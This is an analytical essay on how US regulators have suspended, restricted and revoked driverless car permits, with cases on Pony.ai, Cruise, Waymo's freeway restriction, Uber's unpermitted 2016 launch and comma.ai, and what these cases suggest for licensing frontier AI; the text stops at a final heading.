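# Enforcement against driverless car companies, and what it suggests about licensing frontier AI

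## Who regulates driverless cars, and what it means for enforcement to work

A driverless car is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, without anyone on board having to be ready to take over. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries passengers as a service. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was making more than a million robotaxi passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for state legislators.

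American regulators have suspended driverless car companies' permits, cancelled registrations, prompted recalls, demanded answers under oath and imposed fines. The results matter for proposals to license frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because an obvious worry is that a developer with a lot of money and a lot at stake would contest, evade or ignore the licence. With driverless cars, officials have already had to make well-funded software companies stop. Whether they succeeded depends on which orders each regulator can give and on what counts as success.

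### Washington regulates the car, the states regulate its use

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, sets standards for the vehicle itself, including its brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. The states decide who may drive on their roads and on what conditions, and with a driverless car they make that decision about a company and its software.

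The federal half of this rests on self-certification. NHTSA writes the standards, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets them, and the vehicle goes on the market without any official having approved it. NHTSA checks afterwards, if it has doubts. The order of events is easy to see in Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on the strength of its own certification. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that certification the same day. (A manufacturer whose design cannot meet a standard needs a federal exemption.)

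The order is reversed in the European Union, where a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer therefore bears the cost of delay, and the government can block sales simply by withholding approval.

Self-certification leaves a gap in federal oversight of driving software. For nearly a decade NHTSA has invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments of their driving systems. According to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the agency neither approves nor comments on these assessments, and companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions. So companies don't have to satisfy any federal official that a driverless car drives well before putting it into service.

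States can fill the gap, and they have done so in very different ways. Texas, Arizona and Michigan already let trucks deliver freight with no safety driver, according to the trade publication Trucking Dive, while California requires permits in several stages. California also requires a two-way voice device for emergency crews and a cabin indicator that shows when the software is driving, though Covington thinks federal law may override such design rules. In other areas, the state relies on federal regulation. A company applying for a California permit certifies that its cars meet the federal standards, so the state, too, starts from the company's word. An open federal recall of the driving software gives California grounds to suspend the affected cars at once.

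### California's four permissions

In 2012, California's legislature passed a law allowing self-driving cars to be tested on public roads. The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules in 2014 for testing with a driver and in 2018 for driverless cars. The DMV now decides whether the cars may be on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses charter passenger carriers, decides whether a company may take paying riders in them.

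The lists that the California DMV (2026) publishes, dated 23 October for testing with a driver and 5 November for the other two DMV permits, yield these counts:

| Permission | Agency | What the company may do | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test with a trained person in the driver's seat, without charging fares | 26 |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | Test with the driver's seat empty, without charging fares | 6 |
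| Deployment | DMV | Operate commercially, outside a testing programme | 4 |
| Driverless passenger service | CPUC | Charge passengers for driverless rides | Waymo, among others the CPUC may authorise |

Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox hold the four deployment permits. The Mercedes-Benz permit covers a system for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles per hour that still needs a person in the driver's seat, so only the other three companies may deploy driverless cars in the strict sense. Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary holds only the lowest-level permit, which allows testing with a driver. Many more companies once held that permit, with a peak of 58 according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

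Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules adopted in 2026, the maker of an ordinary-sized car must log 50,000 miles with a test driver before it may apply to test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it may apply for driverless deployment. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The rules do not define "unreasonable", which leaves the DMV a good deal of discretion.

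Two features of the permit system matter for enforcement. First, later permits depend on earlier ones. A company that loses its permit to test with a driver can no longer keep its permit to test without a driver, and the CPUC's permission for driverless rides requires a valid DMV deployment permit. Second, a deployment permit covers only specified places, road types, hours and vehicle models, and the company must go back to the DMV to add to any of them. A growing company therefore keeps needing its regulator's approval, which gives the regulator leverage that a one-off approval would not.

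The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) deals more with riders than with driving. It requires a company to submit a passenger safety plan that covers, for instance, how riders identify the right car and how they reach a human during the trip. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that its approval can come months after the DMV's. The DMV approved a larger territory for Waymo on 21 November 2025, Waymo filed its revised plan on 28 January 2026, and CPUC staff approved the plan on 14 August, 266 days after the DMV's approval. In early 2024, the same sequence took 50 days.

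Cities have no veto over robotaxi services. San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's 2026 expansion, arguing in part that local governments should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their streets. The commission's staff set the protest aside because the commission had already dealt with local control when it created the programme.

### What the rules of April 2026 added

Until the DMV adopted its present rules on 28 April 2026, its only formal responses to a company that broke the rules were to suspend or revoke its permit. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted only two manufacturers that the department had ever taken action against. Enforcement is likely to be rare when even the mildest available penalty shuts down a company's operation.

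The California DMV's new rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also let the department restrict a permit rather than suspend or revoke it. It can cut the number of cars, shrink the area, bar certain roads or weather, shorten the hours, or require a person in the car again. For most violations, it must give 30 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit. It can act immediately on a shorter list of grounds, including a company's misrepresentation of safety information and an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. Asking for a hearing does not put the cars back on the road.

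Police also have a new procedure for traffic violations. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). An officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

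Press reports called these notices tickets, but the rules attach no fine to them. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars would not mean much to a big company anyway, and that the important thing is what happens with the information. A notice entitles the DMV to demand details of the incident, and the DMV can suspend the company's permit if it fails to answer. The DMV also decides whether to treat many notices as a reason to restrict a company.

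Emergency geofencing lets a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher send a company a message that marks out an area for its cars to leave or avoid. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, though a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to get out. The company must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Events during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 support the case for such rules. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

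The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some of these provisions would apply at once and others in stages. The power to restrict permits has no later start date, so it applied from 28 April, when truck makers could also start applying for permits. Notices of noncompliance, geofencing and the 30-second rule began on 1 July 2026. Companies must also file quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures and cars stranded in traffic, starting with the July to September quarter. The rules may still change, because the California Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, have promised to challenge them in court.

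### Four tests of success

People who argue about whether a suspension or a recall "worked" are often asking different questions. There are at least four, and they can have different answers in the same case.

- The stop test: did the activity end? The activity has to be the one the order covered. If a company loses permission to run empty cars and carries on with drivers at the wheel, the order has succeeded on this test.
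- The cure test: did the company fix the fault that led to the order?
- The compliance test: did the company keep to the rules afterwards, including the dull ones about reports and permit conditions?
- The deterrence test: did other companies change what they were doing? This is the hardest to judge, because it requires a guess about what they would have done otherwise, and two disciplined manufacturers are a thin basis for one.

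An enforcement tool can pass the stop test and fail the cure test. Suppose a company runs 80 robotaxis, and on 3 March one of them drives past a road worker's hand-held stop sign and breaks the worker's leg. On 17 March the regulator suspends the company's permit, and by that evening all 80 cars are in the depot. The company retrains its remote staff, describes the new training in a letter and gets its permit back on 30 April. But nobody has changed the software that reads hand-held signs, and in May another of the company's cars drives past a worker's stop sign.

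The regulator in this story gave a clear order and the company obeyed it within hours, but the regulator could not tell a real repair from a plausible description of one. California's rules leave room for the same mistake. To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data describing how it has addressed the problem, and the DMV lifts the restriction once the department is satisfied. That decision depends heavily on how well the department can judge software from material the company has chosen.

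### Three intervals

Speed also matters, and there are three intervals to measure. The order interval runs from the triggering event to the regulator's order, and includes the time officials need to find out what happened, decide what to do, and give any notice the law requires. The halt interval runs from the order until the activity stops, and depends on whether the company is willing and able to recall its cars. The return interval runs from the halt to the day the activity lawfully resumes.

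In the invented case, the order interval is 14 days, the halt interval is less than a day and the return interval is 44 days. The time to halt is the sum of the order and halt intervals, here 14 days, and it matters most to anyone sharing the road with the cars. A short halt interval can be misleading on its own, because a company may park its fleet within an hour of an order that came only after the public had been exposed to the fault for months.

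Real cases are harder to put dates on. A regulator may not learn of a crash, or of its worst details, until weeks later, so counting from the crash combines the time the company stayed silent with the time the regulator took to act. Some companies stop before anyone orders them to, which leaves no halt interval to measure. Others return with a driver in the seat or in a smaller area, and some never return.

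## Suspending, restricting and revoking a permit

California has taken permits away from two driverless car companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, and has barred a third, Waymo, from running driverless cars on its freeways. Pony.ai now operates in China, and Cruise's owner has closed the robotaxi business. Waymo was still carrying passengers on city streets a week after its order took effect. The orders differed in how much driving they stopped, but what each company had to show before it could start again mattered at least as much.

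### What each order stops, and what ends it

A restriction removes part of what a permit allows, such as driving at night. A suspension halts everything the permit covers until the company meets stated conditions, and a revocation ends the permit.

An order applies only to the permit it names, so a company that loses its deployment permit can keep testing the same cars with an employee in the driver's seat.

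Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the deployment rules of April 2026, the actions compare like this:

| Action | What stops | What the DMV must find | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The activity the order lists, such as freeway driving | A legal ground, and that the problem does not require a full suspension | The company submits data on its repair and the DMV is satisfied |
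| Suspension | All deployment of the affected cars | A legal ground | The company describes its repair and the DMV is satisfied |
| Revocation | All deployment of the affected cars | A legal ground | On paper, the same as for a suspension |

The last row is odd because the California rules require the DMV to lift a revocation once the company has dealt with the fault, just as it would lift a suspension. Ordinarily, a company whose permit has been revoked must apply for a new one. A suspension can involve an application too. The California DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it had given Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement. So the two words differ more in severity than in procedure, and people use them loosely. For example, the California Assembly Transportation Committee writes that the DMV "revoked" Cruise's permit, although the department's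 order suspended it.

Under the deployment rule that applied from 2018, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, the DMV could suspend a permit immediately but had to give 30 days' notice before revoking one. Since April 2026, it has been able to do either immediately if it has one of the more serious grounds.

The burden of proof shifts to the company when the order takes effect. The DMV has to find a problem before it can impose an order, but to have the order lifted, the company has to satisfy the DMV that the problem is fixed. When the California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, it wrote only that the company's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely in such cases. It did not have to prove that they lacked that ability. The cars would stay off the road until the department was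 satisfied, so any remaining uncertainty counted against Cruise.

How much the company must then show depends on the wording of the rules. The 2018 deployment rule kept cars off the road until the DMV had verified that the company had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The 2026 deployment rules require the DMV to verify that the company has "described" how it dealt with them, although the next sentence still requires the DMV to be satisfied before the order is lifted. For testing permits, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* mentions only the description. Read literally, this would let a suspended company resume testing after merely describing its fixes. The DMV would probably resist that reading, and its conditions for Waymo in November 2026 were much stricter. But a company disputing its suspension could cite this wording, and the 2018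 deployment rule offered no similar argument.

### Grounds for acting

Some of the legal grounds are administrative, such as a lapse in the company's insurance. The grounds that have mattered in practice are danger on the road and dishonesty towards the department.

The broadest ground is unreasonable risk. Until 2026 the rule for testing permits, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit over "any act or omission" that it found made a company's testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". Besides bad driving, this could include a careless choice of test drivers or silence after a crash. The 2026 rules keep the idea but describe the risk as one of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last item looks like a response to the Cruise crash, in which the car further injured someone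 it had already hit.

Under the 2018 deployment rule, the DMV could also suspend a permit immediately if a company had misrepresented any information related to the safety of its technology, even if its cars were not dangerous. If the DMV cannot trust the videos and logs that a company supplies, it has no good way to tell whether the cars are safe.

The 2026 rules keep this ground and broaden a slower one. Previously, a company could lose its deployment permit, after 30 days' notice, for giving misleading information in a permit application. That ground now covers misleading information in anything a company submits, including data reports and answers to the department's questions. Failing to answer those questions on time is also a ground.

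The 30-day notice applies to restricting a deployment permit as well as to suspending or revoking one, so a restriction is not inherently faster. After receiving the notice, a company has ten days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold before the order takes effect. If the DMV has not reached a decision by then, it must put the order on hold. The DMV's director or an employee appointed by the director makes the decision, so the appeal stays within the department.

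The DMV can act without notice only on a ground from the shorter list. Until 2026, the most flexible ground on the deployment list was a finding, based on the vehicles' performance, that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The 2026 reform gave the DMV a gentler option, but it also replaced this ground with "imminent hazard", which is harder to meet because the danger must be one of severe injury. A fleet that kept stalling at junctions might well have counted as unsafe under the old wording without being an imminent hazard under the new one.

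### Pony.ai loses its permit over code, then over drivers

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California Assembly Transportation Committee, quoting a research report, traces the crash to a tiny rounding discrepancy in the car's calculations. A diagnostic function could wrongly flag the discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

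The DMV quickly withdrew Pony.ai's permit. The company fixed the code right after the crash, and federal officials accepted the fix, concluding that the three affected cars did not need to leave the road permanently. By late 2022 the DMV had allowed the company to test again, but only with a safety driver.

The department acted against Pony.ai a second time, over safety violations involving its test drivers, and restored the permit at the end of 2022. The committee calls the first action a revocation and the second a suspension, but the difference in wording means little, given how it uses those words for Cruise.

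Pony.ai did well on the cure test because it found the faulty code and fixed it before anyone forced it to. Regulators still took about a year to restore its permission to drive, and the restored permission was narrower. A regulator who has just learned that a rounding error can switch off a car's driving system may reasonably wonder whether the software has other faults, since correcting one line of code doesn't rule them out.

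The action over the drivers shows why a state permit can reach problems that federal vehicle regulation cannot. New software would not have fixed Pony.ai's supervision of its staff, but the permit covers the whole operation, so the DMV could stop the testing over problems with staff as well as software. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of California. The timing is weak evidence that the permit actions caused the move, since the company could also do business in another country.

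### Cruise: the crash, the meeting and the orders

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was in some trouble even before the crash that ended its service. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV had no penalty milder than suspension at the time, so it negotiated, and Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet.

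At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible because it clears the traffic lane. In this case, the car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, reaching seven miles per hour, before it stopped again with the person still underneath.

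Officials from the California DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise's representatives the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, Cruise showed them video from the car's cameras that ended when the car first stopped, and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on 13 October.

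On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It gave four grounds:

- for the deployment permit, that the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information;
- for the driverless testing permit, that an act or omission by Cruise had created an unreasonable risk to the public, and that safety required an immediate suspension.

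The car in the crash had been operating under the deployment permit, so the DMV needed a further argument for its order on testing. It reasoned that if a deployed car could drag someone in this way, Cruise's driverless test cars might do the same. The inference was modest, but it extended the DMV's action to vehicles that had not caused harm.

Both suspensions took effect immediately and had no set length. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under the suspended testing permit. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. It said it would stop all driverless operations in San Francisco (KQED, 2023). The CPUC then suspended Cruise's permission to carry members of the public, even for free.

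This is about as good a result on the stop test as a regulator could hope for. Cruise stopped running its cars very quickly and did not try to keep operating while it argued.

Cruise did argue, though, that it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that the company hired to review its conduct, later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in their meetings with regulators, but that internet trouble had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. It also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging in those meetings. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive, but it harshly criticized the company's leadership and its adversarial attitude to regulators.

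This dispute matters more for some of the grounds for suspension than for others. If Cruise's staff played the video in good faith and the connection failed, one can reasonably doubt that they "misrepresented" anything. It is much harder to deny an omission, because on the law firm's own account Cruise relied on a video to convey the most important fact of the crash and did not check that the officials had understood it. The finding that the cars were unsafe did not depend on anyone's honesty, so the DMV could have kept every driverless Cruise car off the road even if it had lost the argument about misrepresentation.

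For a regulator, it is more worrying that the DMV learned of the second movement only because another agency happened to mention it. Without that conversation, the department might have gone on believing for weeks that the car had braked hard, stopped and stayed put.

### How much of Cruise's closure did the suspension cause?

Within days of the orders, Cruise also paused its driverless cars in other states, where California's suspension did not apply. It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California. In late 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and in February 2025 it was confirmed that the passenger service would not return. General Motors still uses some of the technology in Super Cruise, its driver assistance system for private cars.

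The DMV's suspension may have contributed to the end of Cruise. It removed the company's driverless service in San Francisco, where Cruise was competing most directly with Waymo. A robotaxi company that cannot carry passengers still has to pay its engineers, and the longer it takes to return to service, the more its owner has to spend before the service resumes. Meanwhile, Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow under the same two California regulators.

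But the order let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers, and Cruise knew what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. The order also didn't require it to stop operating in Texas or Arizona. The crash and the dispute over the video would have damaged its standing with passengers and other regulators even if the DMV had done nothing, and Cruise also faced fines and a criminal charge over its reporting. General Motors attributed its decision to stop funding robotaxis to the time and money that expansion would take and to growing competition. It was losing large sums on robotaxis and might have made the same decision even if Cruise had kept its permits.

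The suspension probably brought the closure forward and made it much more likely, but it probably wasn't enough to cause it alone. The competition that General Motors cited was partly a result of the suspension, since Cruise stood still for a year while its rival kept going. A parent company with more patience, or more faith in the software, could have paid for a slow return. Cruise is therefore a poor guide to how a suspension would affect a company whose main business is at stake and whose investors are determined to continue.

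The closure came before Cruise had shown the DMV a repair that satisfied the department, so the case also provides no evidence of how well it would have judged one under the cure test.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

California's DMV first made prominent use of its new power to restrict a permit about six months after acquiring it. On 18 May 2026, Waymo vehicles drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway rides, issued a recall, and resumed service later in the year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents.

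The measures did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

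The DMV imposed its restriction on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident and 177 days after the May incidents. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The company therefore cannot avoid the restriction by calling a freeway trip a test. The public learned of the restriction only on 17 November.

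Waymo said that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving, and it paused driverless freeway rides in other states. It can still drive on California's freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake if the car heads for the cones. This should help Waymo gather evidence for a return to driverless operation there.

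To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This requires much more than describing a repair, and it covers more than construction zones, the problem at the centre of the DMV's finding. The requirement also leaves the DMV to decide what counts as reliable. On 18 November the restriction was in force and the DMV had given no timeline for lifting it.

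Waymo's measures after May had plainly failed the cure test. On an optimistic reading, the DMV learned from this and asked for better proof the second time, but road workers were exposed to the risk while it was learning.

### Milder than a suspension, or better aimed?

Cruise lost all its driverless operations in California. Waymo lost only its freeway operations, even though the DMV had found an imminent hazard and earlier measures had failed. The DMV could be going easy on a large and popular company, or it could finally be able to match the restriction to the problem.

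An order can easily be both milder, meaning it burdens the company less, and better aimed, meaning it removes more of the danger for each mile of safe driving it stops. Suppose a company drives a million miles a week, 100,000 of them on freeways, and its cars enter ten work zones a month, nine of them on freeways. Banning the cars from freeways would prevent 90% of the incursions and stop only 10% of the driving. If five of the ten incursions happened on city streets instead, the same ban would prevent only half of them, and a suspension would look more reasonable.

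So the answer depends heavily on whether the fault is confined to freeways. It may not be, because city streets also have construction zones and probably involve more encounters with police cars and fire engines. Waymo's cars are still likely to have trouble with cones at lower speeds. In 2023 the DMV inferred from a crash involving a deployed Cruise car that the test cars might be dangerous too. With Waymo it also extended its concern from deployment to testing, but not from freeways to city streets.

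When the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately suspend or revoke a deployment permit, as well as restrict one. It chose the narrowest of the available orders even though the company's previous repair had not worked. Most regulators treat a repeated violation as a reason to escalate. A company that can still operate in the city also has less reason to hurry than one whose whole fleet is off the road.

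Still, the case for the narrower order is stronger. A car that enters a freeway closure may be travelling fast towards road workers on foot, so a severe injury is much more likely than if it made the same mistake at 20 miles per hour. The reported incidents that led to the order happened on freeways, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the one at Burlingame. The company also claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, suspending the whole service would have pushed many passengers into human-driven cars and put people in the rest of the city at greater risk.

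In October 2023 the DMV also believed that Cruise had withheld information about the most important part of a crash, so it had little basis for declaring some of the company's driverless operations safe and others not. The reported grounds for the Waymo order include no accusation of concealment. A restriction can be enough when the company's account of a fault is credible, because the regulator can then judge which operations to limit. Otherwise it may have to stop all of them until it can find out what is going on.

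There is also a practical advantage. The DMV settled for a voluntary cut to Cruise's fleet in August 2023, but it could issue Waymo a binding order within a week, before anyone was hurt.

On the public evidence, the restriction was better targeted than a suspension would have been, and it was mild mostly for that reason. This judgement could change quickly if the notices of noncompliance that police now issue show Waymo's cars driving into work zones on city streets as well, because the DMV's restriction would then have been too narrow.

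## Operating without the permit: Uber, comma.ai and disputes over definitions

Pony.ai, Cruise and Waymo all held permits, which the DMV could take away. In December 2016 Uber started offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without applying for a permit, so the department had to find another way to stop it. Uber's conduct is closer to the main worry about licensing frontier AI, that a reluctant developer might never apply for a licence.

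### What counts as deploying first

Deploying first means putting a product into service while the regulator says, or would clearly say, that the company needs a permission it does not have. A company can meet this definition even if it sincerely believes it needs no permission and a court would agree.

Three other kinds of conduct can look like deploying first. A company may lawfully use a gap in the law by running a service that no permit covers, if the regulator agrees that it needs none. A company and a regulator may also honestly disagree about what a rule covers. The company is not deploying first if it keeps its cars parked until someone settles the question, or if the rule is so unclear that the regulator has no firm view. Finally, a company may breach a permit it already holds, which is much easier for regulators to deal with because they can suspend the permit.

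### Uber's week in San Francisco

Uber and the DMV had been arguing for three months before the launch. In September 2016 Brian Soublet, a lawyer at the DMV, saw a video of what looked like a self-driving Uber in San Francisco and asked Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, whether the software had been driving. Levandowski answered that a person had been in control and that Uber's cars were not autonomous anyway, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*. Soublet advised Uber to get a permit to avoid confusion. Levandowski declined, writing in an email that "getting a permit further reinforces the misperception that we are an AV", or autonomous vehicle, as quoted in Hawkins's *Uber dismissed warnings about its illegal self-driving test for months, emails show*.

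The permit cost $150, but a holder also had to carry $5 million of insurance or a bond, and report every crash and every time a test driver took over from the software. The DMV published those reports, so anyone could have seen how often drivers had to take over from Uber's software. Operating without a permit therefore "arguably gives Uber a competitive advantage", as Thanawala wrote in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (2016). Legal experts who spoke to The Drive suspected that this was Uber's real motive.

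On 14 December Uber began sending self-driving Volvos to some passengers who had ordered ordinary rides. Each car had a driver and an engineer in the front seats. The DMV wrote to Levandowski the same day that the service was illegal and "must cease" until Uber had a permit, and threatened to seek an injunction. It added that twenty companies already had permission to test, and that Uber's launch would have been lawful with a permit. Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016) includes the full letter.

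On 16 December, with Uber's cars still on the road, the state attorney general's office said it would seek an injunction unless the company removed them immediately (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*). Uber said that day that it would keep them running, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

On 21 December, after talks failed, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and the service ended. Uber said it stopped the service because of the revocation, though KQED reported it was unclear whether the revocation or the stop came first.

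The DMV made its demand within hours of the launch, but Uber took seven days to comply. Cruise obeyed its suspension far more quickly in 2023. Cruise wanted its permits back, whereas Uber had only received letters, which it could ignore until the state took further action.

The delay exposed the public to some danger. A bystander filmed a self-driving Uber running a red light on the day of the launch. Uber blamed human error, but internal documents seen by The New York Times showed the cars were driving themselves when they ran six red lights, as The Drive recounts.

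### Is a car with a driver "autonomous"?

California law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that Uber's cars fell outside this definition because they needed a person to monitor them at all times. The law also expressly excludes driver-assistance systems. Thousands of cars in the Bay Area had such systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, but the DMV did not ask their makers for a testing permit. Levandowski wanted to know why it treated Uber differently.

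Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, called this reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable" in Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016). Companies test self-driving technology because it cannot yet drive reliably by itself, and California's testing provisions require a human to monitor the car. If needing a monitor put a car outside the law, the testing rules would not cover any car. Smith also distinguished Uber from Tesla, which did not call its cars self-driving and whose customers drove them mostly to get somewhere. Uber did call its cars self-driving, and it had them on the road to develop the technology.

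The point about the testing rules is close to decisive, since legislators don't usually write rules that apply to nothing. Levandowski's comparison with Tesla was harder to answer, because it showed that one car could need a permit while another with similar abilities did not, depending on what their makers said the cars were for.

Uber may well have believed its argument. A DMV spokeswoman, Jessica Gonzalez, told Hawkins, "In their minds, they really thought they weren't autonomous." But the DMV had told Uber its view in September, and Uber deployed its cars when it could have asked a court to decide first.

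### Why the DMV cancelled registrations

A regulator cannot suspend a permit it never issued. The DMV could ask for an injunction, but a judge had to agree. According to a California Senate analysis, the San Francisco police could not impound Uber's cars because the law was unclear.

But the DMV also registers ordinary cars, and it is illegal to drive an unregistered car on California's roads. The department could therefore take Uber's cars off the road by revoking their registrations, without going to court or first winning the argument about the word "autonomous". Its formal reason was that it had issued the registrations improperly, because the cars were not marked as test vehicles. According to the Senate analysis, the vehicles themselves "had no problems".

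The manoeuvre worked because the agency that wanted the cars off the road happened to control a second permission the cars needed. An agency that licensed only driving software would have had to go to court.

California's legislature later gave the police a more direct way to enforce the permit requirement. Phil Ting, a state assemblymember from San Francisco, proposed a bill that, according to his office, would have let the DMV fine a company up to $25,000 per vehicle per day for operating without a permit, and would have barred the company from applying for a permit for two years. Critics at the R Street Institute objected in *Self-driving car bill would authorize Cal DMV to do what’s already done* that a two-year ban would be catastrophic for a manufacturer in such a fast-moving field.

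The version that became law in September 2018 left out the fines and the ban, but it let police impound a self-driving car without a permit. To get the car back, the owner must show a valid permit or swear that the car will not drive itself on public roads, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

The legislators probably kept the most useful part, the power to impound cars. If the proposed fines had existed in 2016, Uber's 16 cars could have cost it at most $2.8 million over seven days. Uber, which investors valued at more than $60 billion, might have considered that a reasonable price for a week of publicity. Impounding the cars would have kept Uber from running the service, even if it had budgeted for the fines.

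Uber had moved its cars to Arizona, but on 8 March 2017, 77 days after losing the registrations, it obtained the testing permit it had refused to apply for. The permit covered two cars, and Uber did not immediately let passengers ride in them, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017). The DMV had promised to help Uber get approved quickly and said approval could take less than 72 hours after a complete application, so most of the delay was Uber's own choice.

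### comma.ai gives up after a letter

Two months before Uber's launch, NHTSA put an end to the comma one without banning it. George Hotz's startup comma.ai had planned to sell the device, a box that attached to the rear-view mirror of certain Hondas. It sent commands through the car's own electronics to keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed to the traffic.

On 27 October 2016 NHTSA sent Hotz a letter and a special order, a demand for information that the recipient must answer under oath. Its 15 questions began with how to install the device. The letter "strongly encourage[d]" Hotz to delay selling the device until he could ensure it was safe, according to The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016). NHTSA wanted answers by 10 November, and comma.ai faced penalties of up to $21,000 a day if it did not comply, as Electrek reported. NHTSA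 also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective, according to Fortune (2016).

Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day. He complained on Twitter that the agency had opened "with threats", and wrote that comma.ai would explore other products and markets.

comma.ai did not deploy first, since it had not put the product into service and no permission was missing. Under self-certification, nobody at NHTSA had to approve the device before it went on sale. The Eno Center for Transportation, in *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*, argues that NHTSA was not trying to shut the company down and only wanted what it expects of every other manufacturer. Large carmakers have lawyers and test data for this sort of thing. A startup may have neither, and an order to explain itself under oath can then have much the same effect as a ban. The case shows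 how NHTSA can frighten a small company, which is not much use as a guide to how it would fare against a rich one.

The order ended one device's American launch, but comma.ai later released its driving software, openpilot, as free code that people could install on suitable hardware themselves. NHTSA can question a company about a product it sells, but it has far less control over copies of code that other people have already downloaded. Published AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, pose the same difficulty.

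### Tesla's passenger service keeps a driver

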